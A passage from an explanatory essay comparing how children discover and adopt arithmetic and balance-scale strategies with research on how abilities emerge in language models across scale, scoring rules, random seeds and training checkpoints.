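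The sorted solution times are the best evidence that the children's reports reflect what they did. If the reports had been unrelated to the strategies the children used, sorting by them would have produced five similar sets of times, and the min model would not have fitted one set so well and the others so badly. Videotapes provide a further check, since young children often count aloud or on their fingers. Siegler considers reports valid from about the age of five when the experimenter asks immediately after each problem.

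The errors that Siegler and Stern found also have a consistent direction. Children kept reporting an old method after they had started using a new one. Relying on reports alone would therefore make most discoveries look later than they were and hide some of the overlap between methods, because early uses of the new method would be recorded as uses of the old one. Gestures provide similar evidence. Bower, in *Learning in Waves*, describes research by Martha Alibali on problems such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. Some children pointed only at the 3 and the 5, the two numbers they needed to add, while saying that they had added all four. These children later benefited more from teaching than those whose gestures matched their words.

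Mistry and colleagues used a statistical model of answers and response times to estimate whether 105 second and third graders had remembered, counted or broken up the numbers on each trial, without relying on the children's own reports. The estimates of average strategy use on each problem agreed closely with what the children had said (correlation 0.89). The match for individual children was much weaker (rank correlation 0.19), but children's own reports on two different sets of problems did not agree much better with each other (0.28).

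Reports seem reasonably good at showing which methods a group of children uses on which problems, but much less reliable for showing what one child does. The statistical model assumes that there are three separate strategies, so it is not a fully independent check on whether separate strategies exist.

### Statistical tests of the waves

Siegler illustrated his theory with a drawing in which each strategy rises and falls like a wave, overlapping with the ones before and after it. He intended the drawing as a rough guide, and some time passed before anyone fitted such curves to data. Van der Ven and colleagues did so with 98 children learning single-digit multiplication, who were tested weekly for eight weeks. They report in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) that the results confirmed overlapping waves. Children who moved to more mature strategies also tended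 to become more accurate, and those with better working memory did better in both respects.

Their method later became known as the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model. It gives each child a level of ability that can change from one test to the next. As ability rises, the child becomes less likely to use the most primitive strategy and more likely to use the most advanced one, while the strategies in between first become more common and then less common.

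De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, applied this model to 66 eleven-year-olds. The children saw a row of interlocking gears and had to predict which way the last one would turn. They could trace the push from gear to gear, label the gears alternately "left" and "right", skip every other gear, or use the rule that the first and last gears turn in opposite directions if the number of gears is even. Tracing gave the right answer 73% of the time, labelling 86%, and the two most advanced methods, skipping and the even-number rule, 94%. Over the course of thirty problems, tracing and labelling became slightly less common and the advanced methods slightly more common.

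This is weaker support for overlapping waves than it looks. The model initially fit the data poorly. De Bordes and colleagues improved the fit by dropping one of the ten measurements and allowing two others to be related, but one of their three measures of fit still missed their standard for a good result. They also acknowledge that the model assumes the order of the strategies and cannot test it. The model also assumes that the middle strategies rise and fall, so a good fit means only that the data are compatible with waves. Most of the variety was between children. The average child moved up the ability scale by about 1.1 units during the task, while the standard deviation between children was about 1.4.

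A much larger and longer study, *Children's Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change* (Sievert, Hickendorff and colleagues, 2025), followed 1,947 German pupils, who solved the same five problems, such as 702 − 698, at the end of third grade and again at the end of fourth. Trained assistants inferred the strategies from the pupils' written work, so the results do not depend on verbal reports. In the table, "split" means breaking up both numbers into hundreds, tens and ones, and "jump" means breaking up only one of them.

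| Strategy | Share of answers, grade 3 | Share of answers, grade 4 | Correct, grade 3 | Correct, grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard written method | 55.7% | 55.0% | 71% | 74% |
| Mental calculation | 33.0% | 39.8% | 48% | 61% |
| Split | 5.1% | 2.7% | 50% | 37% |
| Jump | 2.3% | 0.5% | 53% | 65% |
| Other | 3.9% | 2.0% | 21% | 28% |

Sievert and colleagues sorted the pupils into five profiles according to the strategies they used across the five problems, and slightly more than half changed profile during the year. The share who used the standard written method for nearly every problem fell from 48% to 39%, while the share who combined it with mental calculation rose from 17% to 29%. These changes cancelled out in the overall frequencies, so use of the written method looked almost unchanged.

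Another result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Siegler's theory. In third grade, nearly three quarters of the pupils belonged to profiles in which they used one approach almost all the time, either the written method or mental calculation. Some of this consistency may come from the way the researchers classified answers, because they counted any answer without written working as mental calculation, whatever the pupil had done in their head.

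The table also provides a rough test of whether pupils improved by changing strategies. Overall accuracy rose from 60% to 67%. If the pupils had changed strategies as they did, but carried each one out no better than in third grade, accuracy would have stayed at 60%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from better execution. Mistry and colleagues found something similar in 30 children whom they tested twice, one to two years apart. The children became more efficient at remembering answers, but their mixture of strategies did not change significantly. Children clearly do learn partly by changing how often they use each strategy, but this was not the main way they improved in these two studies.

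### Sudden changes of rule

The strongest evidence for steps comes from the balance-scale task, which Siegler himself helped to make famous. A child sees a picture of a scale with weights on both arms and predicts which side will go down. In 1976, Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules. Under Rule I, they compare only the number of weights. Under Rule II, they also consider distance from the centre, but only when the numbers of weights are equal. Under Rule III, they always consider both, but guess when the two conflict. Under Rule IV, which is correct, they multiply weight by distance.

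Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas tested whether children move from Rule I to Rule II in a single step. They used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a gradual change in one thing can produce a sudden change in another. The theory predicts several signs of a true jump, including hysteresis, in which the jump back happens at a different point from the jump forward. For example, a light switch pressed very slowly flips at one point on the way down and at another on the way back.

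In the first experiment, 314 children aged six to ten saw nine scales in a row, each with two weights on either side. The pile on the right started slightly further out than the one on the left, moved outwards one peg at a time, and then moved back. A child using Rule I should say "balance" every time, and a child using Rule II should be right every time. A child on the verge of a change might start with Rule I, switch to Rule II when the difference in distance becomes obvious, and keep using it when the difference shrinks again. But if children simply find large differences easier to notice, they should switch to Rule II and back to Rule I at the same distance.

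In *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), Jansen and van der Maas reported four of the five signs of a discontinuous change they looked for, and concluded that the change of rule was discontinuous. Scores fell into two clusters, with few in between, and some children showed sudden jumps or hysteresis. In a control series, where only the greyness of the weights changed, hysteresis was virtually absent and jumps were rarer.

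Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, re-examined the children's answers and reached a different conclusion. By their count, 26 children made a sudden jump, 7 showed hysteresis, and 11 switched back at the same distance, as expected from a gradual sensitivity. In their figures, 13 of the 26 jumps consisted of getting only the first of the nine items wrong, which could be a slip. In the control series, 9 children produced the same kind of jump.

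They also compared the children's pretests and posttests. On the five items they scored, a child using Rule I gets one right and a child using Rule II gets four. Among children who started with one right and improved, 57% got two or three on the posttest, which fits neither rule. A computer model that learned gradually also produced the two clusters, so they are less informative than they might seem.

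The small number of children seen changing rules during a test doesn't count against steps, because if the change is quick, few children will be going through it during any one test. A later experiment by Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, provides better support for steps. They tested 420 children before and after similar series of pictures. They estimated that 46% of the children who began with Rule I moved to Rule II after seeing the pile move outwards, whether or not anyone showed them the right answers, compared with 6% in a control group that received no feedback. Improvements among children who had started with Rule I were still there two weeks later, whereas most children in Siegler and Stern's study had stopped using the shortcut after a week.

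A few pictures can thus cause a large and lasting change, although tests before and after cannot establish that it happened in one step. Jansen and colleagues suggest, however, that the change from Rule II to Rule III is probably gradual, since children seem to alternate between the two.

The difference between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because old methods may persist longest where they still work. Moving from Rule I to Rule II mainly requires noticing that distance matters, and a child who has noticed this has little reason to ignore it again. But counting from one still gives the right answer after a child has found a faster method.

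### From first use to regular use

The trial-by-trial studies fit a mix of discrete steps and overlapping strategies better than either account alone. Children can discover a new method abruptly, as they did with the cancelling shortcut, but they usually take longer to use it regularly and often fall back on old methods in the meantime. Bower, writing when there were about fifty microgenetic studies, reports that they consistently showed gradual learning, with setbacks as well as advances.

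The pattern appears well before school age. Siegler and Zhe Chen gave 86 toddlers, aged one and a half or two and a half, a choice of six tools for reaching a toy. Nearly all tried three or four approaches, including leaning across the table and asking their mother for help. A demonstration of the right tool made the younger children more successful, but they still often went back to their earlier approaches.

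A large improvement may consist of several smaller discoveries, each fairly sudden. The children in the 1989 study found the shorter way of counting from one before they began counting up from the larger number. Many of the children in Siegler and Stern's study went through a stage in which they did the addition but skipped the subtraction.

In Alibali's research on equations, most children changed their strategies gradually after being taught, but some switched abruptly. The children who switched abruptly were mainly those who had used only one or two strategies beforehand and had then learned a simple procedure for getting the answer. They scored much lower than the gradual learners on new problems that involved multiplication.

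Competition from strategies the child already knows seems to slow the adoption of a new one. Crowley and Siegler, in *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning*, found that children who had an explanation of a new strategy were better able to keep using it despite this interference. It made no difference whether they had thought of the explanation themselves or heard it from the experimenter.

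## Simulations of how learners choose and discover strategies

Old and new methods can compete without children deliberately choosing between them. In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager published a computer simulation of early addition in which two simple rules produce sensible choices. The simulated child answers from memory if it is confident enough and counts otherwise, and each answer it gives becomes easier to remember.

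### Remember if confident, otherwise count

For every problem, the simulation stores a set of possible answers, right and wrong, each with its own strength. Siegler and Shrager called this a distribution of associations. The simulated child draws an answer from memory with probability proportional to its strength. In an example from Siegler, the answer 3 has 0.80 of the total strength for 2 + 1, so the child draws it 80% of the time. The child then says the answer only if its strength exceeds a threshold called the confidence criterion. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread thinly over several answers, so none is likely to pass and the child counts instead.

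A made-up example for 3 + 4 shows how counting leads to recall. Suppose the answer 5, which comes next after "3, 4", starts with a strength of 0.10, and 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 start with 0.05 each. Each time the child gives an answer, its strength rises by 0.05. All the starting strengths are below the criterion of 0.45, so at first the child always counts, getting 7 on 80% of attempts and 6 or 8 on the rest.

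After ten attempts, the answer 7 has gained 0.40 in strength on average and reaches the criterion. The total strength is now 0.85, so the child draws 7 from memory 53% of the time and says it without counting. On the other attempts, the child draws a weaker answer, rejects it and counts.

| Attempts so far | Remembered | Counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 53% | 47% | 91% |
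| 50 | 82% | 18% | 96% |
| 200 | 94% | 6% | 99% |

The child comes to count less often because counting produces correct answers. If the child counted correctly 95% of the time, 7 would reach the criterion slightly sooner, and after fifty attempts the child would be counting on only 12% of them. Similarly, Siegler reports that real children who carry out their backup methods more accurately also tend to remember more answers correctly in addition, subtraction and word reading.

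In this example, the learner goes from never using recall to using it about half the time as soon as the strength of 7 reaches the criterion, although that strength has been rising steadily since the first attempt. The jump would be less sharp if the criterion varied from one attempt to the next. Averaged over many problems that reach the criterion at different times, the use of recall would rise smoothly, much as the abruptly learned skills described by Michaud and colleagues add up to a smooth loss curve. A sudden change on a single problem is therefore compatible with the overlapping-strategies account.

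The same mechanism can recover from a very bad start. Siegler's simulation of multiplication, which uses repeated addition as its backup method, gave wrong answers to 8 × 9 on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end of training it was right 99% of the time. Its counting errors were spread over many different wrong answers, so 72, which every correct attempt produced, gained strength faster than any other answer.

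Early mistakes can still affect later answers. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or make a small adding error and get 33. Children make the same kinds of errors when they answer from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

### Choosing among several methods

The two rules explain why counting fades, but not why it first becomes common. Siegler's more general version of the simulation has three strategies: counting from one, counting up from the larger number and remembering the answer. Each has a strength based on its past speed and accuracy, both on the same problem and on all problems. The chance of choosing a strategy is its share of the total strength. The simulated child uses a form of counting more as it gets better at it, until remembering the answer becomes even faster and more accurate.

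This rule also produces different choices on different problems. Young children are slower and make more mistakes per count when they start from a number other than one, and Siegler gave the simulation the same weakness. For a while, the simulation therefore mostly counted from one to solve 5 + 5, where counting up saves fewer counts, and relied more on counting up to solve 9 + 1. Kindergartners and first graders show a similar pattern.

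Some of the overlap comes directly from the choice rule. If two methods have strengths of 9 and 1, the simulated child will use the weaker one 10% of the time, even if it is worse on every problem. The simulation therefore shows what follows if learners choose this way, but it is not independent evidence that they keep using inferior methods.

A newly discovered method has no record of success, so the simulated child would hardly ever choose it. Siegler therefore gave new methods "novelty points", a temporary bonus that wears off as the child uses them. He justified the bonus partly by the idea that people like to exercise new abilities. The bonus lets a new method spread gradually, but its size affects how quickly the method spreads, so the simulation cannot predict that speed without an independent estimate of the bonus.

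Siegler also pointed out a more obvious gap, which was that the simulation could choose among the strategies he had given it but could not come up with new ones.

### Discovering a new method

Jones and VanLehn's simulation discovered new strategies, moving from the slowest way of counting to counting up from the larger number. It sometimes had to learn when it was not stuck in order to go through the same intermediate methods as children. In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) argued that discovery involves two interacting processes. One strengthens links between problems, methods and answers, and the other, which is metacognitive, monitors the learner's own thinking. They held that neither process alone could explain why children's methods vary so much yet stay within sensible limits.

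Shrager and Siegler (1998) turned this idea into a working simulation, *SCADS*, which keeps a record of the steps it takes. Its attention is limited, and an unfamiliar strategy uses most of it. A strategy needs less attention once it is well practised, and SCADS uses what is left to search the record for possible improvements. One rule removes repeated work. If one order of steps has worked better than others, another rule makes that order a separate strategy.

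When a child adds 2 and 3 by counting out two fingers, then three, and then all five, the final count repeats earlier work. Cutting out the repetition leaves a single count from one to five. Starting with the larger number without counting it out shortens this to "3, 4, 5". Before trying a new strategy, SCADS checks that it takes both numbers into account and discards it if it doesn't.

According to Shrager and Siegler, SCADS resembles children in at least eight ways:

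1. It uses a variety of strategies over long periods.
2. It adapts its choice of strategy to the problem.
3. It discovers the same strategies as children.
4. It discovers them in the same order.
5. It makes discoveries without trial and error.
6. It makes discoveries without having failed first.
7. It applies a new strategy narrowly at first.
8. It applies the strategy more widely after challenging problems.

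The eight matches between SCADS and children are not independent tests. SCADS rejects invalid strategies before trying them, so the lack of trial and error is almost built in. It also searches for improvements when a strategy is running smoothly, so it is likely to make discoveries without failing first. The order of the discoveries and the effect of challenging problems are more informative, because they depend on how several parts of the simulation interact. But Siegler had observed most of the eight patterns in children before he and Shrager built SCADS, so even these two matches are weaker evidence than successful predictions would have been.

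SCADS shows that fairly simple processes are enough to produce this behaviour. It is also a working example of the mixed account, since it constructs new strategies that then have to compete with the older ones.

### The same idea in a small neural network

The early simulations stored associations in tables. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilt the 1984 version as a small neural network. The network works with the numbers 1 to 5 and two operations, counting up and adding, so there are only fifty possible problems.

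For each problem, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer. The more the probability is concentrated on one answer, the higher the network's confidence. If confidence falls below a threshold, the network uses a backup. On counting problems, the program supplies the correct answer, as a parent might. On addition problems, the network counts on simulated fingers, one step at a time, using whatever it has learned about counting so far. Training then adjusts the network towards the backup's answer. The program also keeps a confidence score for each strategy, which changes with the strategy's results and affects how often the network uses it.

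Rahman and Shrager trained the network for 50,000 cycles, with easy problems more common at the beginning. They trained it on counting from the start and varied when training on addition began.

Accuracy on addition was flat for a while and then rose rapidly. After another short plateau, it climbed gradually to almost 100%. Finger-counting became more common before and during the rapid rise, when it peaked. It had several smaller peaks later and then declined to zero.

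The network had both strategies from the beginning, and Rahman and Shrager think it got better at addition because it got better at counting. A modest improvement in each count can make the whole method much more reliable, as in the example of the thirty-step attack. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores might mistake the rapid rise for a new skill.

The network's answers to 3 + 4 changed much as they do in the made-up example. Early in training, it gave some probability to 3 and 4, the numbers in the question, and to 5, the next number in the counting sequence. Miscounting led it to give some probability to 6, 8 and 9 as well. By the end, it gave nearly all the probability to 7.

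Starting addition too early interfered with learning. The network could not yet count well enough for finger-counting to help much, and it was presumably learning from its own wrong answers. Further training soon made up for this.

Rahman and Shrager built in both strategies, along with the procedure for finger-counting and the rule for using it as a backup, and chose the order of the problems. The network learned how to count, how to represent numbers, which parts of a problem matter for each operation, and the sums themselves. This is an advance on the 1984 simulation, which started with biases meant to stand in for a child's experience of counting. But the network could not invent a third strategy, and the backup rule made it use finger-counting whenever its confidence in a remembered answer was low. The design is therefore part of the reason one strategy gradually replaced the other.

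Rahman and Shrager say that large language models inspired the design. They compare finger-counting to an external tool or a step-by-step chain of reasoning, whose results developers can later train into the model. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how language models learn. Nobody gives a language model two methods of addition and a rule for switching between them before training it on text. To find out whether it develops several methods anyway, researchers have to look inside trained models.

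### Stage-like behaviour from gradual change

The psychologist James McClelland used a neural network with no built-in strategies to explain children's progress on the balance-scale task, in which they first compare only the weights and later also consider distance. In *Parallel distributed processing*, he proposed that gradual changes in the connections of such networks could explain several features of children's development.

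The balance-scale network that Schapiro and McClelland describe has twenty input units, one for each possible weight and distance on each side of the scale. These connect to four hidden units, two for weight and two for distance, which connect to two output units, one for each side. An output for the left side above two thirds counts as the answer "left", one below one third counts as "right", and anything in between counts as "balance".

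The training set contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one to five distances on each side. It also contained nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances were equal, so the network had more opportunity to learn about weight than about distance. The network's early preference for weight therefore comes largely from McClelland's choice of examples. He suggested that children might also see weights vary more often than distances, but nobody has established that this is why they attend to weight first.

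Suppose the weights are equal and the left one is further out. During training, the left output might rise from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The network answers "balance" four times in a row and then "left", even though its sensitivity to distance increased by the same amount each time. The influence of distance also depends on two layers of connections multiplied together, so it grows slowly while both are weak and faster as they strengthen.

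Researchers soon disputed whether such a network changes in the same way as children. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and applied tests from catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the results from children.

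Schapiro and McClelland confirmed part of this criticism. They gave the original network the series of pictures that Jansen and van der Maas had shown to children. The network's scores on the other test items fell into two clusters, as the children's had, but it showed no sudden jumps or hysteresis. They then added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each of its own answers, in a way that made later answers more clear-cut.

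| Pattern during the series | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Switching back at the same distance | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network shows that a continuous process can produce all these patterns. But Schapiro and McClelland added the new features after seeing the children's results, and they had tried another way of changing the network during the test that fitted less well. The extended network also rarely made large changes. Its score went from one, as expected under Rule I, to four, as expected under Rule II, in 0.4% of test sessions, compared with 6.7% of children. Five children made a sudden jump only when the difference in distance reached four pegs, a pattern the network never produced in 1,680 sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change rules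 abruptly.

Other researchers used networks that add hidden units as they learn. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling cognitive development on balance scale phenomena*, reported that such networks fitted the children's data better than any previous model, including those based on rules. Quinlan and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, found strong evidence that the same type of network could not master the correct rule, multiplying weight by distance, and tended to acquire rules that nobody had observed in humans. A network can thus match children's average progress while learning something different. Schapiro and McClelland suggest that older children and adults may apply the correct rule by multiplying explicitly, which their own network cannot do.

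McClelland's network also challenges the overlapping-strategies account. Suppose a child answers "balance" when the difference in distance is small but correctly picks a side when it is large. On Siegler's account, the child switches between two rules. Schapiro and McClelland argue that there may be only one process, which responds more strongly to larger differences. If so, researchers who sort the child's answers into two strategies would be counting uses of methods that do not exist separately.

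In a competing simulation by Van Rijn and colleagues, the simulated child either retrieves the idea that distance matters or does not, and retrieving it once makes it easier to retrieve again. With different settings, this simulation can also produce sudden jumps, hysteresis and switching back at the same distance. Schapiro and McClelland point out that its designers had not shown that it could produce these patterns in the right proportions. Even so, the patterns alone are not enough to determine whether the underlying process is discrete or continuous.

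Graded answers may be more useful than a choice among "left", "right" and "balance". The psychologists Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson used versions of the task that let children give graded answers. As Schapiro and McClelland describe the results, a weighted combination of weight and distance fitted the children's responses better than a set of separate rules did, and sensitivity to distance changed gradually with age.

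## Repeated training runs: do abilities switch on?

Graded and all-or-nothing scoring can also make language models appear to improve in different ways. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

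Another of their examples was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the network's design was to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

However, the model size at which an ability appears varies. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

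### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

share of answers with no mistakes ≈ p^L

average number of wrong steps ≈ L × (1 − p)

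For an answer with 20 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Answers with no mistakes | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.85 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate rises from about 1% to 36%, while the number of wrong steps falls steadily from four to one. A small test can easily miss a success rate of about 1%, which makes the jump look even sharper.

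Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers.

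They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers reported on it appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. For LaMDA, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score that also depends on how much probability the model gave the right option.

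Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring could not be the whole reason, since it did not explain why the individual steps improved when they did.

Researchers also disagreed about which score matters. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Jason Wei and others replied that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. This reply is stronger for hazardous tasks, because a cyberattack that fails at the nineteenth of twenty steps may achieve nothing. The danger would then rise suddenly even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic told the magazine that some discontinuities remain even on one-step predictions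 and continuous scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible. Their GPT-3 results could not have ruled jumps out, because they tested one model at each size and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. They also averaged over many problems, which can hide jumps on individual problems, as in the quantization model. To find out whether an ability switches on, researchers need to train the same model repeatedly and examine what happens within each run.

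### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add, using 200 seeds at each model size. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40. To make the task manageable, the researchers marked each digit's position and had the models write their answers backwards.

At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters by accuracy on the longer problems, one low and one high. As the models grew, more runs were in the high cluster. The most common accuracy therefore jumped at a particular size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually. A developer who trained one model at each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth curve, depending on the random seeds.

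The clusters do not seem to come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously with the model's predictions, and the runs still formed two clusters. This score is much less likely to turn a small difference between runs into a large one, because the loss on one token does not compound the errors from forty digits. Continuity alone would not make a score reliable, since p^20 is also continuous in p.

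One change was abrupt even across the whole population of runs. As the number of layers increased, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, although most runs did not succeed until the models were larger. A model may therefore be able to learn an ability at a much smaller size than a developer would normally expect.

A larger model is not always more likely to succeed either. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds at each size. Average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Among the runs that scored above 50%, accuracy improved throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

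Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of trained models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each mixture, they repeated this with 80 different sets of random values.

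When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster remained near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or more. The ability that switched on was therefore mainly giving a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, rather than knowing which answer was right.

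At the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters, which were very unlikely to be noise according to a statistical test. The ordinary training loss formed only one cluster. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at or above chance in every run at this mixture, but size may not be the only reason, because it went through the data five times and the smaller model only twice. All the runs shared the same earlier layers, so they are weak evidence of how much full training runs would differ.

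### Two rules for one problem

Two clusters can form because some models have a skill that others lack, or because the models learned different methods, as in an experiment on English grammar by Zhao and colleagues.

The models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" One rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules give the right answer on every question in the training data. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

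The training data also contained statements for the models to copy, and the researchers varied the share that had the kind of nested structure that favours the correct rule. When that share was 10%, some of the 80 runs scored 0% on sentences where the rules give different answers, and others scored 80–100%. Consistently using the wrong rule also produces a score of 0%, so a model that scored zero may still have learned a method.

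Model size also mattered. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero, so they mostly applied one rule consistently. Three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, so they were not applying either rule consistently. They may have used a mixture of methods, although Zhao and colleagues think they lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly.

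Neither account fully fits these results. The methods compete, as in Siegler's theory, but a larger network is more likely to end up using only one of them. The results come from the end of training, so they do not show whether the networks used both methods for a while before settling on one.

### Catching the moment of onset

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the training of Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. EleutherAI had saved checkpoints every thousand steps, up to step 143,000.

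One task was to finish repeating a list of numbers. Given "4 7 2 9 4 7 2", for example, a model should predict 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs that differed only in random seed learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

In one run of the largest model, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the research. This probability is a continuous score for a single token, so the jump cannot come from errors compounding across tokens or from a pass/fail threshold. But a thousand steps cover about two billion tokens of training text, so the increase could still have been gradual within that interval.

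To explain the jump, the researchers looked at attention, which is how a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. In the repetition task, one important head gives most weight to the previous token. Another finds the place in the first list that matches the current position and copies the number there. Before the jump, both heads spread their weights almost evenly.

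Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the change in attention caused the jump. They gave the same list to the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They then replaced the attention weights of up to sixteen heads in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its attention was directed there.

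The result is good evidence that attention was the limiting factor on these tasks, but the tasks were simple. When the task is to copy a number, finding the right number is nearly all the work, so supplying the later model's attention nearly supplies the answer. An attack on a computer network would also require deciding what to do with the information. The experiment also needs a checkpoint that has already succeeded, so it cannot by itself give advance warning.

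The same pattern appeared in three other tasks. One was continuing a numbered list, and another was working out that the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Before the jump, one of the heads gave a lot of weight to "John", and afterwards it gave most of its weight to "Mary". In this case, the change looks more like a shift from a wrong answer to a right one than like acquiring something from nothing.

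### One method, many examples

The abrupt results came from single examples. When Baherwani and colleagues tested several examples of the same task, a model often learned to solve them at different times. If a skill switched on for the whole task, the model should have learned to solve them all at the same time.

They suggest that a model may learn a method at one point and learn when to apply it at other points. To check whether the examples shared a method, they compared the sixteen most important heads for different lists in the repetition task. Across seven runs of the largest model, the overlap averaged 23%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one run, the overlap was only 7%.

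This is close to the mixed account. A tester who gave the model hundreds of different lists could see the success rate climb over many checkpoints, even though the change on each list was sudden. But the partial overlap could also mean that the model has several related methods, each of which works on some of the lists.

### Why onset is sometimes abrupt

Baherwani and colleagues studied the search for attention patterns directly by inventing tasks for which they knew the right pattern. In one sparse parity task, a network received sixteen bits and had to produce sixteen more, each the parity of three input bits. The network learned the output bits one at a time, each after a long plateau. The order and timing varied with the random seed.

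The right pattern was hardest to find when each output depended on about half of the input bits. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight, so the difficulty roughly follows the number of possibilities. Networks with more attention heads did better. The researchers compare the heads to lottery tickets because having more of them raises the chance that one starts out in a position to find the pattern.

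In another task, the network had to predict the next colour of each cell in a row. That colour depended only on the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed flat before dropping, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about a hundred steps for any row length.

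Whether learning is sudden can therefore depend on how much irrelevant material surrounds the useful information, as well as on what the network has to learn. This might matter for finding a flaw in a large body of software, where the relevant lines may be far apart. But nobody has shown that such abilities appear suddenly for this reason. The invented tasks all kept the useful information in fixed positions, whereas the relevant lines in a program can be anywhere.

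Other experiments have found both sudden and gradual learning in the same kind of network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked what simple classifiers could read from a language model's internal activity during a single training run. The classifiers' accuracy at identifying a sentence's moral or emotional meaning, where changing one word was enough to change the label, rose from chance to a plateau within about a thousand steps. Their accuracy rose more gradually for information that depended on combining several words.

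Transformers can learn addition gradually or suddenly. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), they learned nine-digit addition smoothly. On three-digit addition, where the answer was a single token, one run with the optimizer AdamW suddenly began to solve new problems, and a run with another seed never did. Two seeds are too few to tell how often either result would occur, but the experiments show that networks do not necessarily learn addition in one step.

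### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

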